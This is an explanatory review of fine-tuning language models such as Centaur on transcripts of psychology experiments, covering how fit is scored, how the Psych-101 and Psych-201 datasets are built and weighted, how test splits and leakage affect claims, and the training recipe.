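# Fine-tuning language models on human decisions, and when the fitted models are valid models of human behaviour

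## Fitting a language model to human choices: what is done and what is claimed

Researchers fine-tune language models on human decisions to make them into models of how people choose. They write out the records of psychological experiments as text and train a language model further on them, until the probabilities it gives to the possible choices come close to what the participants did. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Psychologists hope to use such models to predict behaviour, try out experiments before running them on people, and perhaps learn something about the mind, but they disagree about how far a good match to recorded choices supports any of these uses.

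### Two slot machines

Most of the experiments are decision tasks, in which a participant repeatedly picks among options. A standard one is the two-armed bandit, in which the participant chooses one of two slot machines to play on each trial. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version for teaching in which one machine pays a point with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The game lasts 1,000 trials, and the participant can only find out which machine is which by playing.

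A policy is a rule that maps what a person has seen so far to their next choice. It is usually probabilistic. For example, after a particular run of plays and payouts on two slot machines, a person might have a 70% chance of choosing the left machine and a 30% chance of choosing the right. Other examples of policies are staying after a win and switching after a loss, or always repeating the last choice. An experimenter observes only the choices, and quite different policies can produce similar sequences of choices.

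A cognitive model is a psychologist's explicit guess at the policy, with parameters that mean something. The classic one for bandits keeps a running value $Q$ for each machine. After each play it moves the value of the machine just played towards the payout $r$:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result shifts the value. A second rule, called softmax, turns values into choice probabilities:

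$$p(k) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the values influence the choice. When it is zero, the model picks at random, and when it is high, the model nearly always picks the machine with the higher value. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 5$ and both values start at zero, one win on the right-hand machine raises its value to 0.1 and the chance of playing it again from 50% to 62%. A second win in a row raises that chance to 72%. The model describes each participant with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a psychologist can explain in words what each one does.

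### From text predictor to fitted model

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The passage can be the log of an experiment. One bandit session in Centaur's training data starts with instructions introducing two slot machines, B and C, followed by the participant's plays: C for a loss of 8 points, then B for 0, then B for 1. If the log stops just before the next key press, the model's probabilities for "B" and "C" amount to a policy. Any language model therefore has a policy for any task that can be written down, though not necessarily a human one. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) tested an early Llama model on two decision tasks without fine-tuning it, and its predictions of people's choices were close to guessing.

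The choice of starting model matters. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training turns it into, for example, an assistant that follows requests or a reasoning model that works towards correct answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on hundreds of experiments. In almost every pairing, the base model predicted the human responses better. One explanation they offer is that post-training aims at correct answers, while people rely on rules of thumb and have biases, which a base model may have picked up from ordinary human text.

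Supervised fine-tuning moves the model's policy towards the one in the records. It adjusts the network's weights, or a small set of added weights, so that the choices people made in the transcripts become more probable. In principle, fitting the model this way is the same operation as finding the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a participant, but it adjusts millions of numbers, none of which is a named parameter like $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

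### The score

The usual measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For $N$ recorded choices it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(c_t \mid h_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the choice that the participant made on trial $t$ and $h_t$ is everything in the record up to that point: the instructions, what was on the screen, and the participant's own earlier choices and payouts. Lower is better. A model that gave probability 1 to every actual choice would score 0, and guessing among $k$ options scores $\ln k$, which is 0.693 for two options and 1.386 for four.

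An NLL can be converted back to a probability by exponentiating its negative. Centaur reached an NLL of 0.51 on one task with a cover story absent from its training data, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was $e^{-0.51} = 0.60$. Because this is a geometric mean, confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. A model that gave only 5% to the actual choice has an NLL of 3.0 on that trial, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip.

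Whether a score of 60 per cent against 50 is meagre depends on how random people are in the task, since no model can predict a choice that the participant made more or less at random. Wilson and Collins point out that the best attainable score is usually unknown, so the score is useful for ranking models but is a poor measure of how good any of them is.

### From handwritten models to Centaur and its successors

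Psychologists have traditionally written their models by hand, and a handwritten model can have errors that no choice of parameters will fix. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) gave a two-button bandit task with snacks as prizes to 101 people, about two thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder. Healthy participants and those with depression were less likely to repeat a press right after it had won them a snack. Standard learning models predict the opposite at any learning rate, because a win raises the value of the winning action. The team then trained a recurrent neural network, a general-purpose network that carries a memory from trial to trial, to predict each person's next press. The network reproduced the pattern. It also predicted presses better than every conventional model the team tried, in all three groups, when tested on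 people left out of its training.

Flexible networks need a great deal of data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares a 2015 competition, in which 446 people answered 150 choice problems in laboratories, with the later choices13k dataset, which was collected on the crd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and has more than 13,000 problems in which people choose between gambles. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports, in its review of the field, that a network trained on about 13,000 such problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

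Each of these networks handled one kind of task. A language model can handle many kinds, because text can describe a gamble, a slot machine or a memory test in the same format. Binz and Schulz first tried this in 2023 by fitting a small predictive layer on top of a Llama model. Their model beat specialised cognitive models on choices13k and on a bandit task, and after training on both it did better than chance on a third task it had not been trained on. Centaur, released in 2025, was trained on 160 experiments instead of two.

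In 2026, Binz's group and many collaborators assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 208,021 participants that is about three and a half times the size of Centaur's. Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen small models on Centaur's data and found that 0.6 to 1 billion parameters were enough to match the 70-billion-parameter original on new participants in familiar experiments, although larger models were still clearly better on unfamiliar ones. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that earlier datasets could not offer, by having the same people complete several different tasks. They released the records of 591 of these people and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

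### Four claims that a good fit might support

People make different claims based on a fitted model, and it helps to distinguish them because evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts the next choice, meaning that it assigns a high probability to what the participant did next when given the true record of the session up to that trial. A low NLL on participants held out of training is direct evidence for this. Centaur is also strongest on this claim. Binz and colleagues report that it predicted choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where they had such a model to compare.

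A bolder claim is that the model can stand in for participants in a new experiment. The Centaur team says that its model can predict and simulate people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and suggests using it to find designs that produce large effects or to work out how many participants a study needs. A simulation has no real participant, so the model must base each choice on its own earlier choices, and predicting real choices well does not guarantee that it can do this realistically. Wilson and Collins retell an example from the psychologist Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which the participant is a simulated learner and the good option turns bad partway through the task. A model that only tends to repeat past choices predicted the learner's next move better than a model that stays after a win and shifts after a loss. But when the repeating model generates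 its own choices, reward has no effect on them, so it cannot switch to the better option after the change and is useless as a substitute for the learner.

Another claim is that the model represents a particular person or a population such as American adults. A model can predict pooled choices well without describing any individual. Asano and colleagues note that Centaur's data contain no participant who is followed from task to task, so the model learns regularities of the group but is not trained to use a person's behaviour in one task to predict their behaviour in another. Binz and colleagues themselves write that their data lean strongly towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Showing that a model represents a person requires several kinds of behaviour from that person, and showing that it represents a population requires a sample of that population, so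 more choices from the same volunteers are not enough for either.

The most ambitious claim is that the model explains how people decide. The Centaur paper presents its model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on that paper by Pirolli and co-authors, replies that the model leads away from one, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Oh and Gobet, who build such models themselves, also decline to make the explanatory claim, on the ground that the models specify no mechanism and so don't show how a choice comes about. Evidence for an explanation would have to concern the steps between seeing the options and pressing the key, and a score computed from key presses alone provides very little such evidence. A model can also do worse than another on one of the four claims and better on a more ambitious one. For example, the two-parameter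 bandit model may predict worse than Centaur and still teach a psychologist more about learning, provided its mechanism is roughly right.

### Why a match to the data may not be about the people

The central worry about fitting a language model to human choices is that training can give the model almost any policy. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as "Macbeth", who was choosing a condo. Every character weighed five features of the options, and the researchers drew the weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 choices per character, without ever stating the weights, and then had it choose between new options. The weights inferred from its new choices correlated at 0.84 with the random ones, so the model had learned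 preferences that were not taken from any real person.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) defines behavioural induction as changing a model's policy by training it on choices, so that it shows a chosen pattern of behaviour without being instructed to play a role. To induce patterns of depression and paranoia, Milano and Marocco had another language model write 1,000 everyday scenarios for each condition, guided by the criteria in the standard American diagnostic manual, with two healthy and two unhealthy reactions to each scenario. They then trained models to answer with only the number of an unhealthy reaction. On a standard depression questionnaire, the depression-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the depressive answers a probability of 0.88, against 0.13 for a version trained on healthy reactions.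 On a paranoia questionnaire, the depression-trained version scored 0.26 and the paranoia-trained version 0.92. A control version trained to pick negative reactions scored high on both questionnaires, which suggests that the two induced profiles were more than general negativity.

The patterns look clinical, but no patients contributed choices. Milano and Marocco say that their scenarios are an experimental construct and may carry the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. The result still matters for anyone who fits models to real people, because it shows that a coherent, human-looking pattern is weak evidence of where the pattern came from.

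Centaur differs in that its training choices came from people, so some of the regularities in its policy must be human ones. It is uncertain which regularities the training picked up, and something other than human decision-making can get in at three places or more. One is the loss that training minimises, the NLL. It falls whenever the model makes the next recorded choice more probable, and a tendency to repeat earlier choices is enough to do that, as Palminteri's example shows. Another is the prompt format. Transcripts always put the choice in the same place and in the same wording, so part of the gain from fine-tuning may come only from learning which keys are available. The early Llama model of Binz and Schulz did worse than random guessing on their third task, which leaves plenty of room for that kind of improvement.

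A model trained on data pooled from many experiments is shaped by which tasks the pool includes, who volunteered for them, and how many choices each study recorded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, therefore argues that nobody can judge a fine-tuned model's performance without carefully examining its training data.

Evidence now goes against the simplest version of the worry, that fitted models ignore the task and rely only on the sequence of past choices. Oh and Gobet blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received in 27 experiments, but left the choices in place. Their models' predictions fell below chance on average, so the models do use the content of the experiment. It is harder to determine whether they use it as the participants did, and the NLL is not enough to establish this.

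## Assembling the choice data and deciding whom it represents

A fitted model can only learn from the people and tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore determine much of what the model can represent before training, when they choose the experiments, write them out as text and set some records aside for testing.

### From an experiment to a transcript

The usual unit is one transcript per participant, covering that person's whole session in one experiment. It opens with the instructions and then goes through the trials in order. Here is a short invented example:

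```
You are fishing from a boat. In each round you cast your net
on the left (press F) or on the right (press M).
There are 40 rounds. Try to catch as many fish as you can.
```

Round 1. It is sunny. You press <<M>> and catch 2 fish.
Round 2. It is raining. You press <<M>> and catch 7 fish.
Round 3. It is sunny. You press <<F>> and catch 5 fish.
Round 4. It is raining. You press <<M>> and catch 6 fish.
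```

The first three lines are the instructions. The weather is the stimulus (what the participant sees before choosing), and the catch is the feedback. Double angle brackets mark what the participant did. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict only the marked text, so the weather and the catches are part of the model's input but don't count toward its training loss.

The researchers wrote the transcripts for Psych-101, Centaur's training data, by hand. They kept close to the original instructions, simplified where they saw fit, and limited a session to roughly 32,768 tokens. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, includes example transcripts, which show that small formatting decisions can affect what is scored. In the go/no-go task, participants press a key when they see one colour and hold back when they see another. The example transcript puts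 every press in brackets but records holding back as plain text ("press nothing"). The only marked response is therefore the letter X, and Centaur's NLL on the task is 0.0000. Psychologists use this task to measure whether people can hold back, but holding back has no effect on the score.

Transcription loses or garbles other details, and the model learns from the transcript even where it differs from what participants saw. One category-learning experiment used shapes, which the transcript replaces with codes such as 121 for a small black square. In an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, one transcribed item offers a choice between "wait 500$ immediately" and "wait 600$ in one year", which would have made no sense to participants.

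### Psych-101 and Psych-201

| | Psych-101 | Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60,092 | 208,021 |
| Recorded choices | 10,681,650 | 25,906,599 |
| Experiments | 160 | hundreds |
| Source of the transcripts | the Centaur team | researchers who answered an open call |
| Personal details | not in the transcripts | age, nationality, questionnaire answers and others, where available |
| Participants kept for testing | 10% | 10%, at most 100 per dataset |

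Experiments were eligible for Psych-101 if their choice-by-choice data were already public and they could be put into text without losing much information. The team also wanted to cover many areas of psychology, but the dataset still leans towards learning and decision-making.

For Psych-201, Binz and colleagues used social media to ask researchers to submit transcripts to a shared repository. Submissions were lightly reviewed for obvious formatting errors and bugs, so the quality of a transcript depends mostly on the lab that wrote it. The new material includes language experiments, economic games, moral dilemmas, a bandit study run in 11 countries, and versions of standard learning tasks done by children and adolescents.

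Some evidence suggests that widening the data was a better use of effort than adding more people to the old experiments. Oh and Gobet trained models on growing fractions of Psych-101, from a sixteenth to the whole, each containing all 160 experiments. Every doubling helped less than the one before. For their largest model, the NLL fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. They suspect that adding new kinds of task would help more, but they did not test this.

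### Who the participants are

The participants in both datasets volunteered for studies that psychologists ran for other reasons and later shared, so neither dataset is a sample from a population chosen in advance. Binz and colleagues included some cross-cultural studies in Psych-101 but acknowledge that it still has a Western bias.

Researchers can use the metadata in Psych-201 to count how many participants had a given age or nationality, but these counts don't make the volunteers a representative sample. A few dozen Indian participants in an English-language online study, for example, would be a poor sample of India. Labs also record different information about participants. One study may record anxiety scores and another only ages, so a model can learn how anxiety relates to choices only from the studies that measured it.

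Binz and colleagues note that the text format also introduces a selection bias against experiments that cannot be expressed in words, and they see data that go beyond text as the long-term solution. The bias is strongest against tasks that depend on seeing, hearing or moving. Psych-201 lists experiments in which people judged brightness or compared clouds of dots, but a text version has to give the model in words or numbers what the participants had to make out by eye, so a model that does well on the transcript has not done the same task.

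Neither dataset links a person's data across tasks, as Oh and Gobet point out, although the original studies sometimes had this information. In Psych-101, a single source study supplied four tasks (remembering letters, recalling digits, go/no-go and recognising letters), with 470, 472, 463 and 471 participants, who are almost certainly mostly the same people. Because the transcripts do not link them, the total of 60,092 participants probably counts some people several times, and the model cannot learn that someone with a poor memory for digits also tends to do badly with letters. Asano and colleagues built their Cross-Psych-101 dataset to keep such links.

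### How much each person counts

The number of participants can be a poor guide to whose behaviour shapes the model. Suppose that a researcher pools two experiments with 100 people each. In experiment A each person makes 10 choices, and in experiment B each makes 300. A therefore contributes 1,000 choices and B contributes 30,000. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the average losses (NLLs) on the two experiments, a loss averaged over all choices is

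$$L = \frac{1{,}000\,L_A + 30{,}000\,L_B}{31{,}000} \approx 0.03\,L_A + 0.97\,L_B$$

B has 30 times the influence of A, although the two have equally many participants. A change that lowers the loss on B by 0.01 reduces the overall training loss even if it raises the loss on A by 0.2. That would be a severe loss of fit on A, since guessing between two options gives a loss of only 0.693.

Psych-101 is more imbalanced than this example. The participant and choice counts below come from Binz and colleagues' preprint, and the other columns are calculated from them.

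| Experiment | Participants | Choices | Choices per person | Share of all participants | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles (choices13k) | 13,735 | 1,097,375 | 80 | 23% | 10% |
| Money now or later | 11,937 | 142,236 | 12 | 20% | 1.3% |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 11,122 | 2,611,240 | 235 | 19% | 24% |
| Pumping up a balloon before it bursts | 1,331 | 1,496,974 | 1,125 | 2% | 14% |

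These four experiments out of 160 supply half of all the choices. Each press of the pump counts as a choice, so when the loss is averaged over choices, one balloon participant has as much weight as 94 participants in the money experiment. The money experiment is one of the cross-cultural studies the team added to make the data less Western. It supplies a fifth of the participants but just over a hundredth of the choices, so it offsets the Western bias much less than its number of participants would suggest.

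The share of choices overstates the effect of the balloon task. Most pump presses are easy to predict, and Llama had an NLL of 0.075 on them before fine-tuning, so training could change little. On the money task its NLL was 0.734, which is worse than guessing.

A researcher can change the weights. Averaging within each person first, and then across people, gives A and B equal influence. Averaging within each experiment first would give a study of 73 people the same weight as one of 13,735. The right choice depends on the claim. For a claim about a population, each group's weight should match its share of that population, which requires knowing who the participants were.

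The choice of base model can also alter the data, because every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Oh and Gobet report that half of the sessions in Psych-101 are longer than 4,183 tokens and that the longest has 44,599. Their models with a window of 32,768 tokens lost 2.5% of the trials, while one with a window of 4,096 lost 39.6%, all from the longer sessions.

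### What each split can test

Before training, researchers hold back part of the data for testing, and how they divide the data determines which claims the test can support.

The most common method is to split the data by participant. Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested on the remaining 10%. This shows whether the model can predict new people from the same pool in an experiment it was trained on. The test participants often face the same questions as the training participants. In the example transcript from choices13k, the participant presses a key five times for each pair of gambles. If that holds throughout the dataset, about fifteen people in the training data answered each problem that a test participant faces. A model could do well by learning what people usually choose on each problem, without learning anything that carries over to new problems.

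Researchers have to hold back whole experiments to find out whether a model could help plan a new study. The Centaur team first tested the model on a Psych-101 task with a new cover story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. They then changed the structure, using a bandit task with three options. The training data included bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the new task lay between familiar ones. Good results on tests like these support using the model for modest variations on known designs.

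Testing the claim that a model works for any experiment that can be described in words requires splitting the training and test data by kind of task. Binz and colleagues kept every study of logical reasoning out of Psych-101 and tested Centaur on questions modelled on the American law school admission test. They also tested it on six other experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. When they mapped all the experiments by the similarity of their instructions, most of the test experiments lay at the edge of the map, which suggests that they were unusual. However, the logic test was not fully separate from the training data. The preprint's references show that it comes from the same published study as a grammar test in the training data, on which 3,192 people answered multiple-choice questions and estimated their own scores. The two tests may well share wording and layout, which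 can improve a model's predictions even if it has not learned how people reason about logic.

Success on one split does not guarantee success on another. Oh and Gobet's smallest models, for example, fell behind on unfamiliar experiments. None of these three splits tests whether a model can represent a different population. To test that, a researcher would have to leave out, say, everyone from one country or everyone over 60, and see how well the model predicts them. The metadata in Psych-201 allow this test where the studies recorded the relevant details.

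### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test data reached the model during training. The simplest case is a held-back experiment that ends up in a later training set. The Psych-201 study list includes all nine experiments that the Centaur team held back to test generalisation, so anyone who trains on all of Psych-201 has to find new experiments for that test.

Leakage through the base model is harder to rule out. Llama had read a large part of the public internet before anyone fine-tuned it, and most of the experiments in question come from published papers. Binz and colleagues looked for signs of memorised text with a method called LogProber. It adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of a text, and fits a curve to the running total:

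$$f(x) = -A\,(1 - e^{-Bx})$$

where $x$ is the position in the text. With an unfamiliar text the total keeps falling, because every new word is somewhat surprising. With a memorised text it falls at first and then levels off, because the model knows what comes next, and this shows up as a high $B$. The team treated $\log B \geq 1$ as a warning sign and found no experiment in Psych-101 that reached it.

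This is reassuring about only one kind of leakage. The team ran the check on each transcript up to the first human choice, so it covered the instructions but not the choices. They had also written the instructions themselves, so that text was unlikely to appear word for word in Llama's training data. The training data may still have included the original article, with its description of the task and of what people typically did, and LogProber would not detect that. Comparing Centaur with the original Llama helps somewhat, since both were trained on the same articles, but fine-tuning could also improve a model's use of what it learned from them.

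The problem is worse for newer base models. The training part of Psych-101 has been freely available online since 2024, so models built from more recent web text may have been trained on the transcripts themselves. Researchers have to request access to the test parts of both datasets, so web crawlers are less likely to collect them. The cleanest test uses an experiment first run after the base model's training text was collected. Such a test matters most when simulated choices will be used as evidence about people.

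## Training on recorded choices: the standard recipe and its settings

Once the transcripts are ready, fitting a large language model to them takes about five days on a single graphics processor. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur with standard tools, and many later studies follow their recipe with small changes.

### Centaur's recipe

The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, but the team's Nvidia A100 processor holds only 80. The team therefore compressed each parameter to four bits, reducing the total to about 35 gigabytes, and kept the compressed parameters fixed throughout training.

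All the learning happens in adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input $X$ by a large matrix of weights $W$, and an adapter adds a correction to the result:

$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

Training adjusts only the two new matrices, $L_1$ and $L_2$. The fixed number $s$ scales the correction. $L_1$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $L_2$ expands them back to full width, so the rank $r$ limits how many aspects of the input the correction can respond to. Centaur's adapters have rank 8. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a rank-8 adapter has 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 67 million fixed ones. Centaur has adapters on all the linear layers, and together they make up 0.15% of the model's parameters, or about 100 million numbers.

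During training, the model processes transcripts in batches of 32. After each batch, the training program shifts the adapter weights slightly to make the recorded choices more probable. Binz and colleagues went through the data once, which took roughly 1,700 shifts for about 54,000 training participants with one transcript each. They also tried training for longer, but the model overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training participants that did not carry over to new people. Their published training script nevertheless specifies five passes. Oh and Gobet, who noticed the discrepancy, suspect that the team kept an early version of the model.

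The average NLL on new participants fell from 0.58 for the original Llama to 0.44 for Centaur, which means the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from 56% to 64%. The fit improved in every experiment.

Oh and Gobet used the recipe to train fourteen smaller models. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of human behaviour, applies a similar procedure to one small and one large model. It compares each with its untuned version to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size.

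| Setting | Centaur | Oh and Gobet | *BehaviorBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama 3.1 70B | fourteen, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.3-70B |
| Adapter rank | 8 | 4 to 64 | 8 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Longest input, in tokens | about 32,768 | 32,768 for most models | 2,048 |
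| A100 hours per model | about 120 | 3 to 49 | about 60 and 600 |

The limit on input length depends on the kind of data. A window of 2,048 tokens is enough for a short scenario and an answer, but more than half of the sessions in Psych-101 would not fit.

### Why only the choices count

In ordinary language-model training, every token counts towards the loss, whereas Centaur's loss covers only the marked responses. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the tokens of a transcript, and let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is part of a response and 0 if it is not. The loss is then

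$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adapter weights. Machine-learning researchers call this a masked cross-entropy loss. If every response is a single token, it is the same quantity as the NLL.

Without the mask, the model would mostly be trained to predict text other than people's choices. Psych-101 contains 254 million tokens of text and 10.7 million choices, so if each choice takes up one token, choices make up about 4% of the text. Much of the rest is the researchers' own wording, which hardly changes from one participant to the next. The remainder includes outcomes generated by the experiment, such as slot machine payouts, and learning to predict those would teach the model about the slot machine rather than the participants. Binz and colleagues say they used the mask so that the model would focus on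 behaviour and not on completing instructions.

The masked tokens still affect what the model learns, because training adjusts how the model uses them. For example, the model has to use the last payout to predict the next key press.

This loss also rewards realistic probabilities over confident guesses. Suppose that in some situation a share $q$ of people press the left key, and the model gives that key probability $p$. The average loss is

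$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and it is lowest when $p = q$. If 70% of people press left, a model that gives left 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 95% has an average loss of 0.93, although both models favour the same key. The "situation" includes everything in the transcript so far, so the model can give different probabilities to two people who see the same options but have chosen differently before.

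### Starting from a base model

Centaur's starting model had no post-training. That was a sensible choice, given that Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that base models predict people better than the assistants and reasoning models built from them. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions on Psych-201. For each experiment, they divided the difference in NLL between the two versions by the spread of the scores, which gives an effect size called Cohen's $d$. Averaged over experiments, post-training made predictions worse by $d = 0.11$ for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images.

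Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these effects are very small. But Centaur's whole improvement over Llama on Psych-101 was only $d = 0.20$. The loss from post-training is therefore about half the gain from fine-tuning on human choices, although the two figures come from different datasets.

The disadvantage of instruction-tuned models relative to base models in predicting people has grown across the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so a researcher who moves to a newer instruction-tuned model can miss part of that improvement.

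Overconfidence may explain part of the difference in NLL between base and post-trained models, but it isn't the sole cause. A model is overconfident if it gives left a probability of 95% when the person presses left 70% of the time, and the example above shows how much this worsens its NLL. If post-training only made models overconfident, they would still give the highest probability to the same option as their base models, and that option would match the person's choice equally often. Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the post-trained models' top option matched less often. Post-training had therefore changed the top option in some cases.

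The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. The main comparison left out the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive, but adding it made those models do worse.

The study measured these models before any training on human choices, so it does not settle how much the starting model matters after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might remove most of the disadvantage, at least on familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet used only base models, citing this study among their reasons, while *BehaviorBench* uses Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released only as an assistant. A direct test would be to fine-tune a base model and its assistant version on the same transcripts and compare them on new experiments.

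Further training does not always make a model less human-like. In the same study, Centaur predicted responses in experiments outside its training data better than the original Llama did, by an average of $d = 0.28$ with a standard error of 0.10. The large standard error leaves the size of the improvement uncertain, but the direction is clear.

### Does the training data have to be human choices?

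Binz and colleagues tested whether extra training on any data would improve Llama's predictions of human choices. They used three other models that developers had made from Llama for following instructions, role-play or reasoning. None predicted the choices in Psych-101 better than the original Llama. Oh and Gobet repeated the comparison with smaller models and got the same result.

Oh and Gobet also tested two models that other teams had trained on other kinds of human behaviour. Be.FM's training data include economic games, personality questionnaires and behavioural science papers. Socrates was trained on social science experiments to predict how a person with a given profile would answer a question. Oh and Gobet report a modest gain for Be.FM on the kinds of task that its data share with Psych-101. Over all 46 tasks, however, its average NLL was 0.99, slightly worse than guessing (0.98)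 and the Llama base model of the same size (0.92). The two versions of Socrates did far worse, with averages of 8.65 and 15.07.

Oh and Gobet conclude that learning how a population answers doesn't prepare a model to follow one person from trial to trial, and can even interfere with it. They may be right, but Socrates scored too poorly to support that conclusion. An NLL of 15 means that the model typically gave the actual response a probability of less than one in three million. Guessing at random among the available keys would score much better. Even in the go/no-go task, where the only marked response is the letter X, the smaller Socrates model scored 12.55. It was mostly failing to produce an answer in the expected format. Both Be.FM and Socrates also started from instruction-tuned models, so comparing them with a base model doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of post-training.

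The controls therefore show only that training on transcripts like those in Psych-101 improves predictions on Psych-101, and that general training for assistants does not. Other tests are needed to determine how much of this gain comes from learning about people and how much from learning the format.

### Size, rank and participants in familiar experiments

Oh and Gobet varied model size, adapter rank and the number of participants separately. For their main comparisons they used eight of their fourteen models, five from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama, because the others differed in age and context window as well as size. Their averages give each task equal weight, so they are not comparable with the 0.44 reported for Centaur, which is an average over choices.

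On new participants in familiar experiments, fine-tuning improves predictions about ten times as much as increasing model size. Fine-tuning lowered the NLL of the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528, a gain of 0.203. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model instead gained only another 0.019. The typical probability given to the actual choice rose from 48% to 59% with fine-tuning, and to 60% with 23 times as many parameters. Fine-tuning improved the 14-billion-parameter model less, by 0.138, because larger models already predict people better before fine-tuning.

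A higher rank can make up for a smaller model. Oh and Gobet used their own measurement of Centaur, an NLL of 0.524, as the score to match. Matching it took 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8, and 1.7 billion at rank 16. From rank 32 upwards, 0.6 billion was enough. The 0.6-billion-parameter model at rank 64 did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model at rank 4 (0.513 against 0.516).

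These thresholds call for caution because when Oh and Gobet ran Centaur themselves, its NLL was on average 0.024 higher than the published values across 46 tasks. That difference is larger than the entire gain from increasing model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The median difference was only 0.006, so a few tasks account for most of the average. Some of the difference arises because the published tables merge several versions of the same task into one value. Oh and Gobet suspect that differences between software versions in how the four-bit weights are unpacked also contribute. A small model that matches Centaur on one computer might therefore fall slightly short of the published score.

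The other reason is the multiplier $s$ in the adapter equation. With the variant of the method and the settings that Oh and Gobet used, $s$ equals the square root of the rank, so it rises from 2 at rank 4 to 8 at rank 64. A larger multiplier makes each training step change the model more, so some of the benefit of a high rank may come from faster learning during the single pass rather than from the extra capacity.

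Going from a sixteenth of the participants to all of them produced a total gain of 0.046 for the largest model, with each doubling adding less than the one before. A sixteenth of the participants, or about 3,400 people, therefore provides two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. This is encouraging for a lab that wants to train a model on its own data, but the 3,400 people came from all 160 experiments, so the result may not apply to a lab with 3,400 people in a single experiment.

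### New experiments

The models' scores varied more on experiments that were not in their training data. Oh and Gobet tested the eight models, all with adapters of rank 16, on 18 such experiments from Psych-201. Scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide as the range of 0.509 to 0.537 on experiments that were in the training data. The largest model in each family did best on the new experiments.

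The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size lowers the NLL, before and after fine-tuning.

| | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning nearly removes larger models' advantage in familiar experiments, because small models learn from the transcripts what large ones already had. Most of the advantage remains in new experiments. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones.

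Fine-tuning can make a small model's predictions worse. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in and try to ignore its meaning. Fine-tuning raised the NLL of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this task from 0.28 to 0.63, while it lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter model from 0.21 to 0.15. Binz and colleagues had seen something similar with Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur trained in the same way, which did well close to its training data but was less reliable further away.

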